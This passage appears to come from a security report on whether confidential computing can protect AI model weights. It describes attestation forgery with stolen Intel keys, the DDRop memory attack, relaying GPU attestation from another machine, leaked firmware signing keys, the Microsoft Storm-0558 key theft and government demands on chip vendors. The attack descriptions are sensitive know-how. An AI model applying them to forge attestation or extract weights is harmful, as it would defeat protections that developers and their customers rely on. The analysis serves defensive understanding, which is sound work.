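WireTap had already shown that such a forgery can obtain a secret. The researchers used a false quote to join Secret Network's test network and received its consensus seed, which the network gives only to nodes that pass attestation. An AI developer's key release works in much the same way. WireTap concluded that networks like Secret Network should not let arbitrary parties become trusted nodes based on attestation alone.

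### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang's team also used a stolen Intel key to get past NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without stealing anything from NVIDIA. They tested dstack, Phala Network's software that lets developers run packaged applications in TDX with few changes. They could present the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if the GPU were in their own.

The team then ran two applications without TEE protection. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, which are interactive documents for writing and running code, and the other was a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation. A user who checked the processor's and GPU's reports would have believed that their conversations were protected on both chips.

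The GPU's report was genuine. It showed that a real NVIDIA GPU was running the right firmware in confidential mode, but not which computer the GPU was in. The key-release service's nonce does not prove which computer the GPU is in either, because an attacker can forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere.

The developer normally relies on the measured software in the confidential virtual machine to collect the report from the GPU in the same server. If the processor's report is false, the developer has no evidence about that software, and so no reason to think the GPU is in that server.

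This makes the GPU's report a much weaker second check than it appears. In the key-release sequence NVIDIA describes, a service could receive two valid reports and send the model key to a computer that doesn't protect it. The attacker would need access to one genuine GPU in confidential mode, but might be able to rent one.

### DDRop and missing writes

TEE.fail only reads traffic on the memory bus. Battering RAM showed in 2025 that a device could also interfere with that traffic. The device made different addresses point to the same memory, which DDR5's redesigned command format prevents. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, put the cost of the hardware at less than 50 euros.

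In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google described another way to interfere with DDR5 memory (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). Their device introduces an error into a write command, so the memory module discards the command and keeps the old data. The device then blocks the module's error signal from reaching the processor.

The processor cannot detect this because the memory encryption does not guarantee freshness, the property that data read from memory is the latest version written there. Old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester's team compares the encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, in which nobody can tell that a new line is missing.

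On TDX, the researchers used missing writes to take over the page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical locations in memory. Intel's TDX module keeps these tables encrypted and out of the host's reach. The module fills each new table with empty entries, but DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps old data that the attacker prepared. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address. The researchers report that this step works every time.

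They used this access in two attacks. The first switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Because the setting is encrypted with the victim's key, the attacker cannot choose its new value exactly, but each attempt has a 50% chance of success. After copying the memory, the attacker restores the original data, and the virtual machine keeps running with its attestation status unchanged. On a model server, this could expose the weights or the key that decrypts them long after the server passed its checks.

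In the other method, the attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and gives it a false identity by overwriting its launch measurement with that of a legitimate machine. Intel's TDX module then produces a valid report with the false measurement. Unlike in TEE.fail, the attacker does not steal the server's key, because the genuine server signs the false report itself.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode checks whether encrypted memory has been altered. It blocks the debug-mode attack because that attack changes data encrypted with another machine's key. The mode does not stop an attacker from changing the measurement of their own virtual machine. A developer who required it would protect its running servers better, but could still release the model key to an impostor. The mode would not help against TEE.fail either, because that device does not alter memory.

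DDRop affects AMD's SEV-SNP less than Intel's TDX, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. DDRop can interfere with SEV-SNP's protected virtual machines, but the researchers reported forged attestation only on TDX. Like TDX, SEV-SNP lacks a freshness guarantee, so it shares the underlying weakness. SC Media says software alone cannot easily fix this weakness.

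DDRop is also more practical than TEE.fail in a working data centre. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow the memory bus to suit second-hand laboratory equipment. DDRop runs at full speed on a compact board. De Meulemeester and colleagues say someone can install the board in minutes and then carry out the rest of the attack in software. The team has published the board designs and firmware.

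### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat models

Intel and AMD both say they do not promise protection against these attacks. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that AES-XTS offers limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data when an attacker has physical access. It said it had stated these limits in 2021 and did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. Its position did not change after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says the company plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

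The vendors have been consistent in their technical documents, but Intel makes broader claims about TDX elsewhere. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, an Intel article about a joint security review with Google, Valamehr (2026) says the goal is to protect workloads even against "malicious insiders". TDX is meant to stop a data-centre insider such as an administrator with a remote login, but not a technician who replaces memory modules, and one person can hold both jobs. A customer who reads only the general description could easily miss this distinction.

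De Meulemeester and colleagues answer the objection about physical access by listing people who could have it, including rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors with access to server racks. An attacker could also tamper with a server or its memory modules in transit, and a government could compel a data centre to grant access.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* takes a more favourable view of large cloud companies and considers data-centre security reasonable to rely on for most threats. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. Someone using TEE.fail there would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a live server and collect the data without colleagues noticing. These attacks are indeed much harder inside a guarded building than in a laboratory. DDRop makes that security less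 reassuring, though, because one technician with a few minutes and a plausible reason to open the server could install it.

Guards at the developer's chosen data centre also cannot stop attackers from taking keys from servers elsewhere. According to the essay, a TDX quote from Google Cloud contains no signature from Google showing where the server is, so a forged quote from somebody's basement could look the same. Intel advises customers to learn how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says that operators can identify the certificates of the servers they control. Attestation alone does not show where a server is, who controls it or how well it is protected, so several blockchain projects have since begun to check servers' locations or accept only approved machines.

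A used Xeon server carries the same risk as a used Milan server. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, the forum user Elod pointed out to Intel that someone could extract a key months or years before a server enters service. An inspection on arrival would find no interposer, because the thief would no longer need one.

### Revoking a stolen key

Intel decides whether to revoke a PCK. It issues both the PCK certificates and the lists of revoked certificates, according to its *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*. A developer can refuse a server in its own release policy, but it cannot make other customers' verifiers reject the stolen key.

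Intel also has to learn that someone has stolen the key, and the thief is no more likely to reveal the theft than an attacker with a Milan chip's secret. Customers can check quotes without contacting Intel, so Intel may never see a forged one.

Intel described how it handled this problem in EPID, an older SGX scheme. It kept one list of private keys that it knew were compromised because someone had given it the keys, and another of signatures from keys that it only suspected were compromised. Intel does not appear to have published what evidence it now requires before revoking a PCK, or how long the decision takes.

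Elod asked Intel in a post which recovery methods it supports, how long they take and when verifiers would start to reject material signed with the stolen key. The post had 244 views and no replies. Without an answer from Intel, a developer cannot put an upper limit on how long a key known to be stolen would keep working.

Publishing a revocation adds a further delay. Intel distributes revocation lists through an online service, and its set-up guide tells operators to run a caching service that keeps copies of the information needed to check quotes. A verifier that relies on an old copy will accept a revoked key until the cache fetches a new list. The developer can shorten this part of the delay by refreshing its cache more often, but it cannot control how quickly Intel adds the key to the list.

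The owner of a compromised server can also perform an SGX factory reset, which gives the server a new platform identity. This helps most if the developer checks a signed statement of who owns each server. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for such statements, tied to the platform identity. After a reset, statements about the old identity no longer apply, so a quote forged under that identity would fail the ownership check. A developer who checks only Intel's certificates would not get this protection, and the stolen key would presumably keep working until Intel revoked its certificate or the certificate expired.

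A firmware update may make a stolen PCK less useful for a while, since the key should lose its top rating when Intel raises the required firmware level. But Intel told Chuang's team that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, so an attacker who still has the server could install the new firmware and extract the new key in the same way.

Revocation would help even less after a DDRop attack. The thief's virtual machine gets its false report from a genuine server whose attestation key has not leaked, so there is no stolen key to discover. Intel could revoke the server's certificate if it learned of the attack, but by then the developer would have released the model key, which revocation cannot take back.

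## Signing keys leaked by computer manufacturers

Researchers needed skill, and sometimes special equipment, to extract a key from an Intel or AMD chip. Computer manufacturers have leaked signing keys in much simpler ways. Between 2022 and 2025, private keys turned up on a public code-sharing site, in data that a ransomware gang published, and inside a download meant for customers.

Manufacturers use these keys to approve the software that starts a computer. An attacker cannot use a leaked one to sign an attestation report or certify a chip, so the leak does far less harm to confidential computing than the leak of a chip vendor's key would. The harm is greater on ordinary servers, where attestation depends on the start-up firmware.

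### How Intel Boot Guard works

When a computer starts, it first runs firmware (the BIOS, or UEFI in its modern form) from a flash memory chip on the motherboard. Someone who alters this firmware can control whatever loads after it, and reinstalling the operating system does not undo the change. Intel Boot Guard makes the computer check the firmware's signature before running it.

Binarly, a company that specialises in firmware security, pieced together much of how Boot Guard works because Intel had not documented it publicly. Binarly's *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022) describes these steps:

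1. The processor loads microcode that Intel has signed.
2. The microcode approves a checking module, which Intel has also signed.
3. The module reads a hash from fuses in the chipset. The computer's manufacturer burned this hash in on the production line, and it identifies the manufacturer's main public key.
4. A file signed with the main key approves a second key.
5. A file signed with the second key gives the correct hash for the first block of start-up firmware.
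6. If the block matches, the computer runs it.

A manufacturer that leaks only the second private key can issue a firmware update in which the main key approves a new second key. It cannot replace a leaked main key, because nobody can rewrite the fuses. Anyone who has the main private key can approve a second key of their own and sign altered firmware, which the computer will accept for as long as it is in use.

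Three of the four leaks below involved Boot Guard keys.

| Leak | How the private key got out | Products known to be affected | Can the key be replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Lake source code, 2022 | A user posted it on GitHub | 47 | No |
| MSI, 2023 | A ransomware gang stole and published it | 116 or 166 | No |
| PKfail, reported in 2024 | Someone posted it on GitHub behind a weak password | Almost 900, counting similar test keys | Yes |
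| Clevo, 2025 | Clevo included it in a firmware update package | 15 firmware images | No |

### The Alder Lake source code

In autumn 2022, a GitHub user called LCFCASD published 6 GB of firmware material for Intel's Alder Lake processors. LCFC is the name of a company that makes computers for Lenovo. The material combined Intel's reference code with additions by Lenovo and the firmware supplier Insyde, and included private keys. Matrosov and Pagani of Binarly write in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025) that it remains unclear whether the user made an honest mistake or meant to do harm.

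Binarly found eight keys, a main and a second key for each of four product lines, but at first found no firmware in use that relied on them. A debug setting in the leaked code suggested that the keys were for development, and Binarly thought they would most likely never appear in a product.

Devices from several manufacturers used the leaked keys. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) identified Intel and Supermicro devices that used a leaked LCFC key. By 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had counted 47 affected products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. They listed five Boot Guard keys, compared with the eight reported earlier. The earlier figure may include duplicates, because Binarly had noticed that Lenovo used the same key for both purposes on some desktop computers.

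Firmware updates cannot help these products, because the leak included the main keys. Binarly recommended treating such machines as if they had no Boot Guard.

### The MSI breach

In spring 2023, the ransomware group Money Message stole 1.5 TB of data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. The group demanded $4 million, according to Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023), and began publishing the data when MSI did not pay. Matrosov and Pagani found four Boot Guard private keys in the leaked data, along with 27 keys for signing firmware updates to 57 MSI products.

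Binarly has given two figures for the number of MSI products that use the leaked Boot Guard keys. The security company Duo and Dark Reading both reported 116 in May 2023, but Binarly's article that July gave 166. The larger figure does not seem to be a later correction, because Wccftech's *MSI Breach Leaks Intel BootGuard & OEM Image Signing Keys*, written in the week the gang released the files, already put the total for both kinds of key at over 200 products. Adding the 57 products that use the leaked image signing keys gives 223 with the larger figure, but only 173 with the smaller one.

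Binarly has not explained the difference. The two figures differ by a single digit, so one may be a typing error. The lower figure is better to use because Matrosov and Pagani repeated it in 2025 and tied it to the four keys.

The leaked update keys and Boot Guard keys are more dangerous together. Binarly (2023) explained that an attacker with administrator rights could use them to install altered firmware through the normal update process, without another vulnerability. Other researchers had already signed altered firmware with a leaked Boot Guard key and installed it on an MSI device. MSI could presumably change its update keys, but it cannot change the Boot Guard hashes in computers it has already sold.

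The stolen data also included a key that unlocks debugging for the parts of a chip that the computer manufacturer controls, but not the deeper debugging state that Intel reserves for itself. Binarly found the same key in ASUS source code and on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. Binarly thought the key might be left over from pre-production work.

Binarly's 2023 article also listed Supermicro among the companies affected by the MSI leak. Supermicro disputed this in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*, saying that, based on its review at the time, the breach did not affect its products. The 2025 count is consistent with Supermicro's statement, since it links Supermicro to the LCFC keys and lists only MSI devices for MSI's Boot Guard keys.

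### The PKfail test key

PKfail concerns Secure Boot, a separate check that comes after Boot Guard. The start-up firmware uses Secure Boot to decide which operating-system loaders may start. A master key called the Platform Key controls the lists of approved and banned software.

American Megatrends (AMI) supplies firmware that computer manufacturers adapt to their own machines. AMI gave them test Platform Keys for development, with certificates named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Many manufacturers shipped products that still contained the test keys. AMI's *An Efficient Approach Toward System Development Requires a Commitment to Best Practices* (2024) says the keys should never have remained in finished systems.

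In January 2023, someone published a GitHub repository containing AMI's code, the computer maker AAEON's version of it, and the private half of one test key. Only a four-character password protected the key, according to a news report quoted in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024). AMI had GitHub take the repository down in June 2023.

When Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024, it listed almost 900 affected devices and 22 untrusted keys, according to TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue*. The oldest affected firmware dated from 2012. These figures cover more than the GitHub leak, which exposed only one of the keys. The others were also unsafe because, as Binarly's *PKfail* points out, firmware suppliers had generated them and different manufacturers shared them. An attacker could have obtained such a key from any company that had a copy.

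Binarly also set up a website where people could upload firmware for checking. By October 2025, users had uploaded 13,125 images, and Matrosov and Pagani reported untrusted keys in 1,380 of them. The affected machines included servers, cash machines and voting machines, according to Binarly's *PKfail* (2024).

Unlike a Boot Guard hash, a Platform Key can be changed after the computer leaves the factory. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, advises owners to install their manufacturer's latest firmware and points them to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key. But Intel's *PKFail* (2024) says that all the Intel products on Binarly's list have reached the end of their support and will get no updates.

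Matrosov and Pagani found almost no firmware released in 2025 that still used the test keys, but some firmware from that year still relied on Boot Guard keys from the LCFC and MSI leaks. A manufacturer updating an older machine's firmware has to keep using the key that the machine's fuses accept.

### The Clevo update package

Clevo, another Taiwanese company, makes laptops and firmware for other computer brands. One of its firmware update packages included a program that contained both Boot Guard private keys, so anyone who downloaded the package could read them. A discussion on a firmware forum revealed the mistake, and Thierry Laurion reported it to Binarly in March 2025.

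Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 15 firmware images that rely on the leaked keys. Twelve are for Gigabyte laptops, one is for an XPG laptop, and two are labeled only "NoteBook". Some are successive versions for the same laptop, so the list covers fewer than 15 models. But Binarly searched only its own firmware collection, so it may have missed other affected products.

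Clevo has reportedly withdrawn the firmware package that contained the keys, but it had announced no fix by October 2025, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025). To use the keys, an attacker must be able to write to a laptop's flash memory, either in person or through a privileged software update. Google told the centre that its cloud does not use this firmware. The centre had no answer from Amazon or Microsoft, but neither is likely to run cloud servers on firmware made for Clevo laptops.

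### Whether any of the keys were Intel's

After the MSI leak, Intel told Duo that computer manufacturers generate Boot Guard keys themselves and that "these are not Intel signing keys". Some early reports described the leaked keys as Intel's own.

In a later blog post, *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, Intel said that, to its knowledge, none of its production signing keys had leaked, and that it protects those keys in hardware security modules. It acknowledged that the leaks contained some Intel keys, but said these were pre-production or test keys it had given manufacturers for development. Some of these keys had ended up in finished products.

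Binarly found that the Alder Lake material included a private key for the Integrated Sensor Hub, a small processor that handles readings from a computer's sensors. Intel sometimes lets manufacturers sign firmware for this processor, but to Binarly this key seemed to sign firmware that Intel had written. Intel says all its leaked keys were test keys, but it does not discuss this one in its blog post. If it was a test key, Binarly's finding would suggest that Intel used it for more than examples.

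Binarly also found the same Boot Guard keys in products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel's own server business. The keys should differ if each manufacturer generates its own. Binarly first suspected that Intel was generating keys for the manufacturers. Intel then explained in a technical paper that some production systems used example keys from its reference code.

That explanation is plausible, but calling them test keys understates the problem. Once a manufacturer burns the hash of an example key into a computer's fuses, the computer's security depends on that key, and every company that received the reference code may have a copy. Intel can reasonably blame manufacturers for ignoring its instructions, but its own server business apparently ignored them too.

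Binarly's main criticism was that nobody checked the finished products. It also noted that most tools for signing Boot Guard firmware are designed to read the private key from an ordinary file. A company that keeps its key this way will probably end up with it on developers' computers, where someone can easily copy it into a source-code repository or an update package. A hardware security module would have prevented such copying.

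### What a manufacturer key can do to attestation

Many ordinary servers support a form of attestation that uses a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) and doesn't need a TEE. The TPM stores hashes of the firmware and software as each part loads, then signs them on request. The TPM does not calculate most of these hashes itself, so a verifier has to trust the code that does. Intel (2024) describes Boot Guard as a "Static Root of Trust for Measurement", which means the chain of hashes starts with it when the computer turns on.

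With a leaked Boot Guard key, an attacker could install altered firmware that passes the signature check and then records false hashes for everything it loads. A careful verifier might still detect the change, because Intel's checking module can record a hash of the first firmware block before running it, and any change to that block would change the hash. To do this, the verifier would need to know the correct hash for every version of the manufacturer's firmware.

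A leaked manufacturer key does less damage to a confidential virtual machine. AMD designed SEV-SNP to treat the server's start-up firmware as untrusted, like the hypervisor, so an attacker who takes over that firmware gains only a kind of control that AMD already assumed a hostile operator would have. The launch measurement covers the virtual machine's own firmware, not the server's. An attacker also can't use a manufacturer's key to sign the Secure Processor's firmware or obtain the chip's root secret.

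TDX takes the same approach. Intel signs all the code that a TDX customer has to trust, and a computer manufacturer's key cannot sign any of it. Altered start-up firmware should therefore not be able to forge a quote or read a confidential virtual machine's memory. Most of the computers affected by these leaks could not run TDX. The MSI keys, for example, affect 11th- to 13th-generation Core processors, which Intel makes for desktops and laptops.

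An attacker who controls the start-up firmware can still benefit if the chip vendor's own protections have a flaw. This firmware runs while the processor is setting up those protections, and both RMPocalypse and FABRICKED broke SEV-SNP during that period. A dishonest operator may not need a leaked key to try such an attack. The key is more useful to an outsider who has broken into an honest operator's server, because it could let them control each restart.

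An AI developer may be more exposed through its own computers. It might run its key-release service on an ordinary server, or build its virtual machine images on an engineer's laptop. Altered firmware on the server could let an attacker change the release policy or copy the model key. Altered firmware on the laptop could add a backdoor to the image before the developer calculates the expected measurement. The confidential virtual machine would then pass attestation because its measurement would match the one the developer approved.

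None of Binarly's accounts of these four leaks lists an attestation root key from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Intel's assurance covers only its own production keys, and only leaks it knew about when it made the statement.

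## Break-ins at key holders and government demands on vendors

Most of the keys that computer manufacturers leaked were their own. A chip vendor's firmware signing key or attestation root key would be worth far more to an attacker, who would have to steal it or persuade someone at the vendor to use it. A government could also order the vendor to sign something.

Hackers stole signing certificates from NVIDIA in 2022, but not ones that its chips rely on. The closest documented parallel to the theft of an attestation root key is a breach at Microsoft that became public in 2023. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken one iPhone's protection. Apple fought the order, and the government withdrew before a higher court could rule.

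### The 2022 intrusion at NVIDIA

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and stole internal data, including two certificates for signing Windows software and their private keys. Within about two weeks, researchers were finding malware signed with the stolen certificates.

Lapsus$ claimed it had been in NVIDIA's systems for a week. It demanded $1 million and a share of an unspecified fee for a way around NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining. According to Threatpost, the group took 1 TB of data, including hardware schematics, firmware, drivers and the email addresses and password hashes of more than 71,000 employee accounts. NVIDIA had only 18,975 employees, so some of the accounts may have belonged to former staff. NVIDIA said the hackers took "employee passwords and some Nvidia proprietary information", according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates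 that malware can abuse* (2022), but it did not confirm the amount.

Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* attributes this to an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate unless a trusted timestamp shows when the developer signed it. Malware authors used the NVIDIA certificates to sign password-stealing tools, remote-control programs and a Windows driver. A Microsoft security director advised administrators to block the affected drivers with a Windows policy. Mike Parkin of the security company Vulcan Cyber told Threatpost that most Windows users lacked the skill to do this, and that Microsoft should stop accepting the certificates.

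These certificates are valid only for signing Windows programs. An NVIDIA GPU uses other keys to check its firmware, so the thieves could not have used the certificates to sign GPU firmware or an attestation report. Threatpost's list of the stolen data includes firmware, but no firmware signing keys or attestation keys. NVIDIA's statement was too brief for outsiders to confirm that nothing more sensitive was stolen.

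The rest of the data could still help someone attack the GPUs. Lapsus$ published source code and documentation for Falcon, a family of small controllers inside NVIDIA's chips. Anyone with the source code can look for vulnerabilities without breaking the encryption on NVIDIA's firmware.

Hackers have since claimed to have data from other chip vendors. In June 2024, someone using the name IntelBroker offered to sell what they described as AMD source code, firmware and other files. AMD said the intruder had accessed only a limited amount of information about the assembly of certain products, on a supplier's site.

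### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In 2023, a hacking group used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to forge proof that it had logged in, then read US officials' email. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and believes it spies for China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. The board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated.

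When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 had a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign these tokens for consumer accounts, so the group could forge a token in any consumer's name without their password or a break-in to the identity system.

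The key should not have worked on company and government accounts, which use different signing keys. But Microsoft had started listing both sets of keys in one place for its customers' convenience, and had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell them apart. The mail service checked that the signature was valid but not whether that key was allowed to sign for that account. As a result, the stolen key gave access to almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. A key-release service that accepted a Gemini Lake certificate for a TDX server would have the same flaw.

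Storm-0558 broke into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could also have accessed other applications that accepted tokens signed with the key. Microsoft thinks the group chose its targets carefully to avoid detection.

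#### A month of unnoticed use

Microsoft found misuse of its signing key dating back to mid-May 2023, but it may have started earlier, because the logs normally went back only 30 days. The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices, and did not realise until 26 June that someone else was signing tokens with its key.

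The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence that recorded each time a program opened a mailbox, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual access. Few other victims had these records. Microsoft's own systems didn't catch the forged tokens, although the Cyber Safety Review Board found that some other cloud companies had controls that could have.

An AI developer would probably have less evidence than the State Department did. The intruders had to read the email on Microsoft's servers, which left a record. Someone who used a forged attestation report to get a model key could decrypt a stolen copy of the weights on their own computer, where the developer has no logs.

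After Microsoft disabled the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any new signature had to come from the intruders. This helped Microsoft recognise their activity and look for other victims. A chip vendor could not disable a stolen root key so easily, because its genuine chips depend on it too.

#### How the key got out

Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The company investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography.

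In September 2023, Microsoft said that Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key from a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. By Microsoft's account, the key had ended up in the dump accidentally, and someone had then moved the file to a less protected network. In 2021, Storm-0558 had broken into the account of an engineer with access to that network. But Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that its account was wrong, admitted this to the board in November, and corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

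Microsoft still thought the most likely explanation was some operational error followed by the 2021 break-in. If that is right, Storm-0558 may have had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. Microsoft had no logs to confirm this, and the group may have taken other keys too. The board considered it much worse to lose a key by unknown means than by known means, because the company then cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed the key.

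The 2016 key was still valid because Microsoft had put off retiring it, which it had planned to do in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer signing keys by hand until that year, when the process contributed to a major outage and Microsoft stopped it altogether. Chip vendors have a similar reason to leave old keys in place.

#### What applies to chip vendors

An attestation root key is only partly comparable to Microsoft's key, which belonged to a system that signed tokens for users all day. A root key that stays offline is easier to guard. The keys that sign NVIDIA's attestation tokens and the intermediate keys that certify individual chips are more like Microsoft's.

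In 2011, hackers broke into the security company RSA and stole the secret keys behind SecurID, a device that generates login codes and had tens of millions of users. Because RSA had kept these keys, the thieves did not have to tamper with any of the devices. A break-in at Intel's database of Root Provisioning Keys or AMD's store of VLEK seeds could similarly expose the secrets these vendors keep about each chip, without any tampering with the chips themselves.

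Industry investigators have linked Storm-0558 to the RSA theft and to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies. Google's investigators found that the group behind that campaign had looked for the engineers who worked on login code and for where companies managed their login keys. Such attackers would presumably be interested in a chip vendor's keys.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended several controls to cloud companies. Some would transfer to chip vendors better than others.

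| Recommended control | Effect it could have had at Microsoft | Use for a chip vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Replace keys automatically and often | The 2016 key would have stopped working before 2023 | Practical for keys that sign short-lived tokens, but customers build the root certificate into their verifiers |
| Check each credential against a record of those issued | The mail service would have rejected the forged tokens | Could expose a certificate the vendor never issued, but not a report signed with a genuine chip's stolen key |
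| Limit the scope of each key | The stolen key would have opened fewer accounts | AMD already has a separate root key for each product |
| Isolate keys in dedicated hardware | Storm-0558 would have found the key harder to copy | Reportedly in use for AMD's root keys |
| Log all access to keys, and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires | Microsoft might have learned how the key got out | Developers would have to rely on the vendor to read the logs |

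### The alleged intelligence operation at NVIDIA

A hardware security module would not stop an attacker who recruits or deceives an employee with authority to sign firmware, because the attacker doesn't need to copy the key. Microsoft looked for an insider after the 2023 theft and found no evidence of one, but foreign intelligence services target people at technology companies.

In November 2026, NVIDIA's board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang admitted to an extramarital affair, apologised and said he would cooperate. CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang*, citing the New York Times, said US intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to him was a spy for China's Ministry of State Security. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations a smear campaign, according to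 The Korea Times' *What we know — and what we don't* (2026). NVIDIA's board said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. Huang later resigned but returned after 11 days.

None of these allegations involves signing keys or firmware, and a chief executive would not normally sign firmware himself. But he can appoint the people who do and set the budget for supervising them. An AI developer has no say in how NVIDIA investigates such a case, and may never learn the full findings.

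### The order to Apple

In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The phone slowed down repeated passcode guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones. The FBI wanted software that would remove these limits so that a computer could try every passcode. An iPhone accepts only system software signed by Apple, so the judge ordered Apple to provide a signed file, which Apple could restrict to that phone.

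Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that the All Writs Act of 1789, which the government had relied on, did not allow a court to make a company write such software, and that governments would demand the software again once it existed. In a March filing, the Justice Department said it had not demanded Apple's source code and signing key because it expected Apple to like that even less, but suggested that Apple could hand them over instead of writing the software.

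The department dropped the case later that month, after someone outside Apple helped the FBI open the phone. A federal magistrate judge in New York had meanwhile refused to make Apple unlock a different phone under the same law. Neither decision was binding on other courts, so the dispute did not settle whether the US government can compel a company to sign software for use against its customers.

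A similar order might require a chip vendor to provide firmware that copies the memory of a particular server. The vendor could probably make the firmware work only on that server, since AMD's firmware, for example, can read the chip's identifier. Apple's customers knew about the 2016 order because Apple fought it in public. Some national-security orders forbid the recipient to discuss them, so an AI developer might not find out that its chip vendor had received one.

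Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so the people who control their keys are within reach of US courts. Other governments may have some leverage too. If a factory abroad could certify GPUs, as NVIDIA's factories do for some network equipment, its host government might be able to force the staff to certify a fake GPU, though not to sign firmware.

Apple never supplied the software, and none of the cases described here involved Intel, AMD or NVIDIA signing malicious firmware. But if a vendor signed malicious firmware for a few servers, outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the signature would be genuine and they rarely get to examine the firmware on someone else's server.

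### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' proposals for tracking exported chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, NVIDIA had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Its announcement included no technical evidence.

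NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company as saying "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." NVIDIA also argued that hackers could exploit any secret control built into a chip.

Nobody has publicly substantiated the Chinese accusation, and the regulator had a political reason to make it, because China was trying to reduce its dependence on American chips. But customers can do little to confirm NVIDIA's denial while so much of the GPU firmware remains closed. Even if the denial is true, it covers only the current chips and firmware. NVIDIA could later sign an update that adds a remote control, so customers who accept its updates also have to trust its future decisions.

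### Location checks in AI chips

The US proposals that the Chinese regulator mentioned are meant to stop smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the US export control agency has too few staff and resources to track chips through complicated international supply chains. In May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chip makers to add location verification technology to their chips before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

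One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A computer at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the computer measures the delay. Signals move through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server that sent the request. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. However, the check depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. A smuggler who had extracted the key could leave a small computer in a permitted country to sign replies in place of the chip.

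A location check could require new vendor code, though it does not read model weights. The House committee text from March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows mechanisms based on software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical inspections. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some such mechanisms may need only a firmware or driver update, so a vendor might be able to add them to chips already in use.

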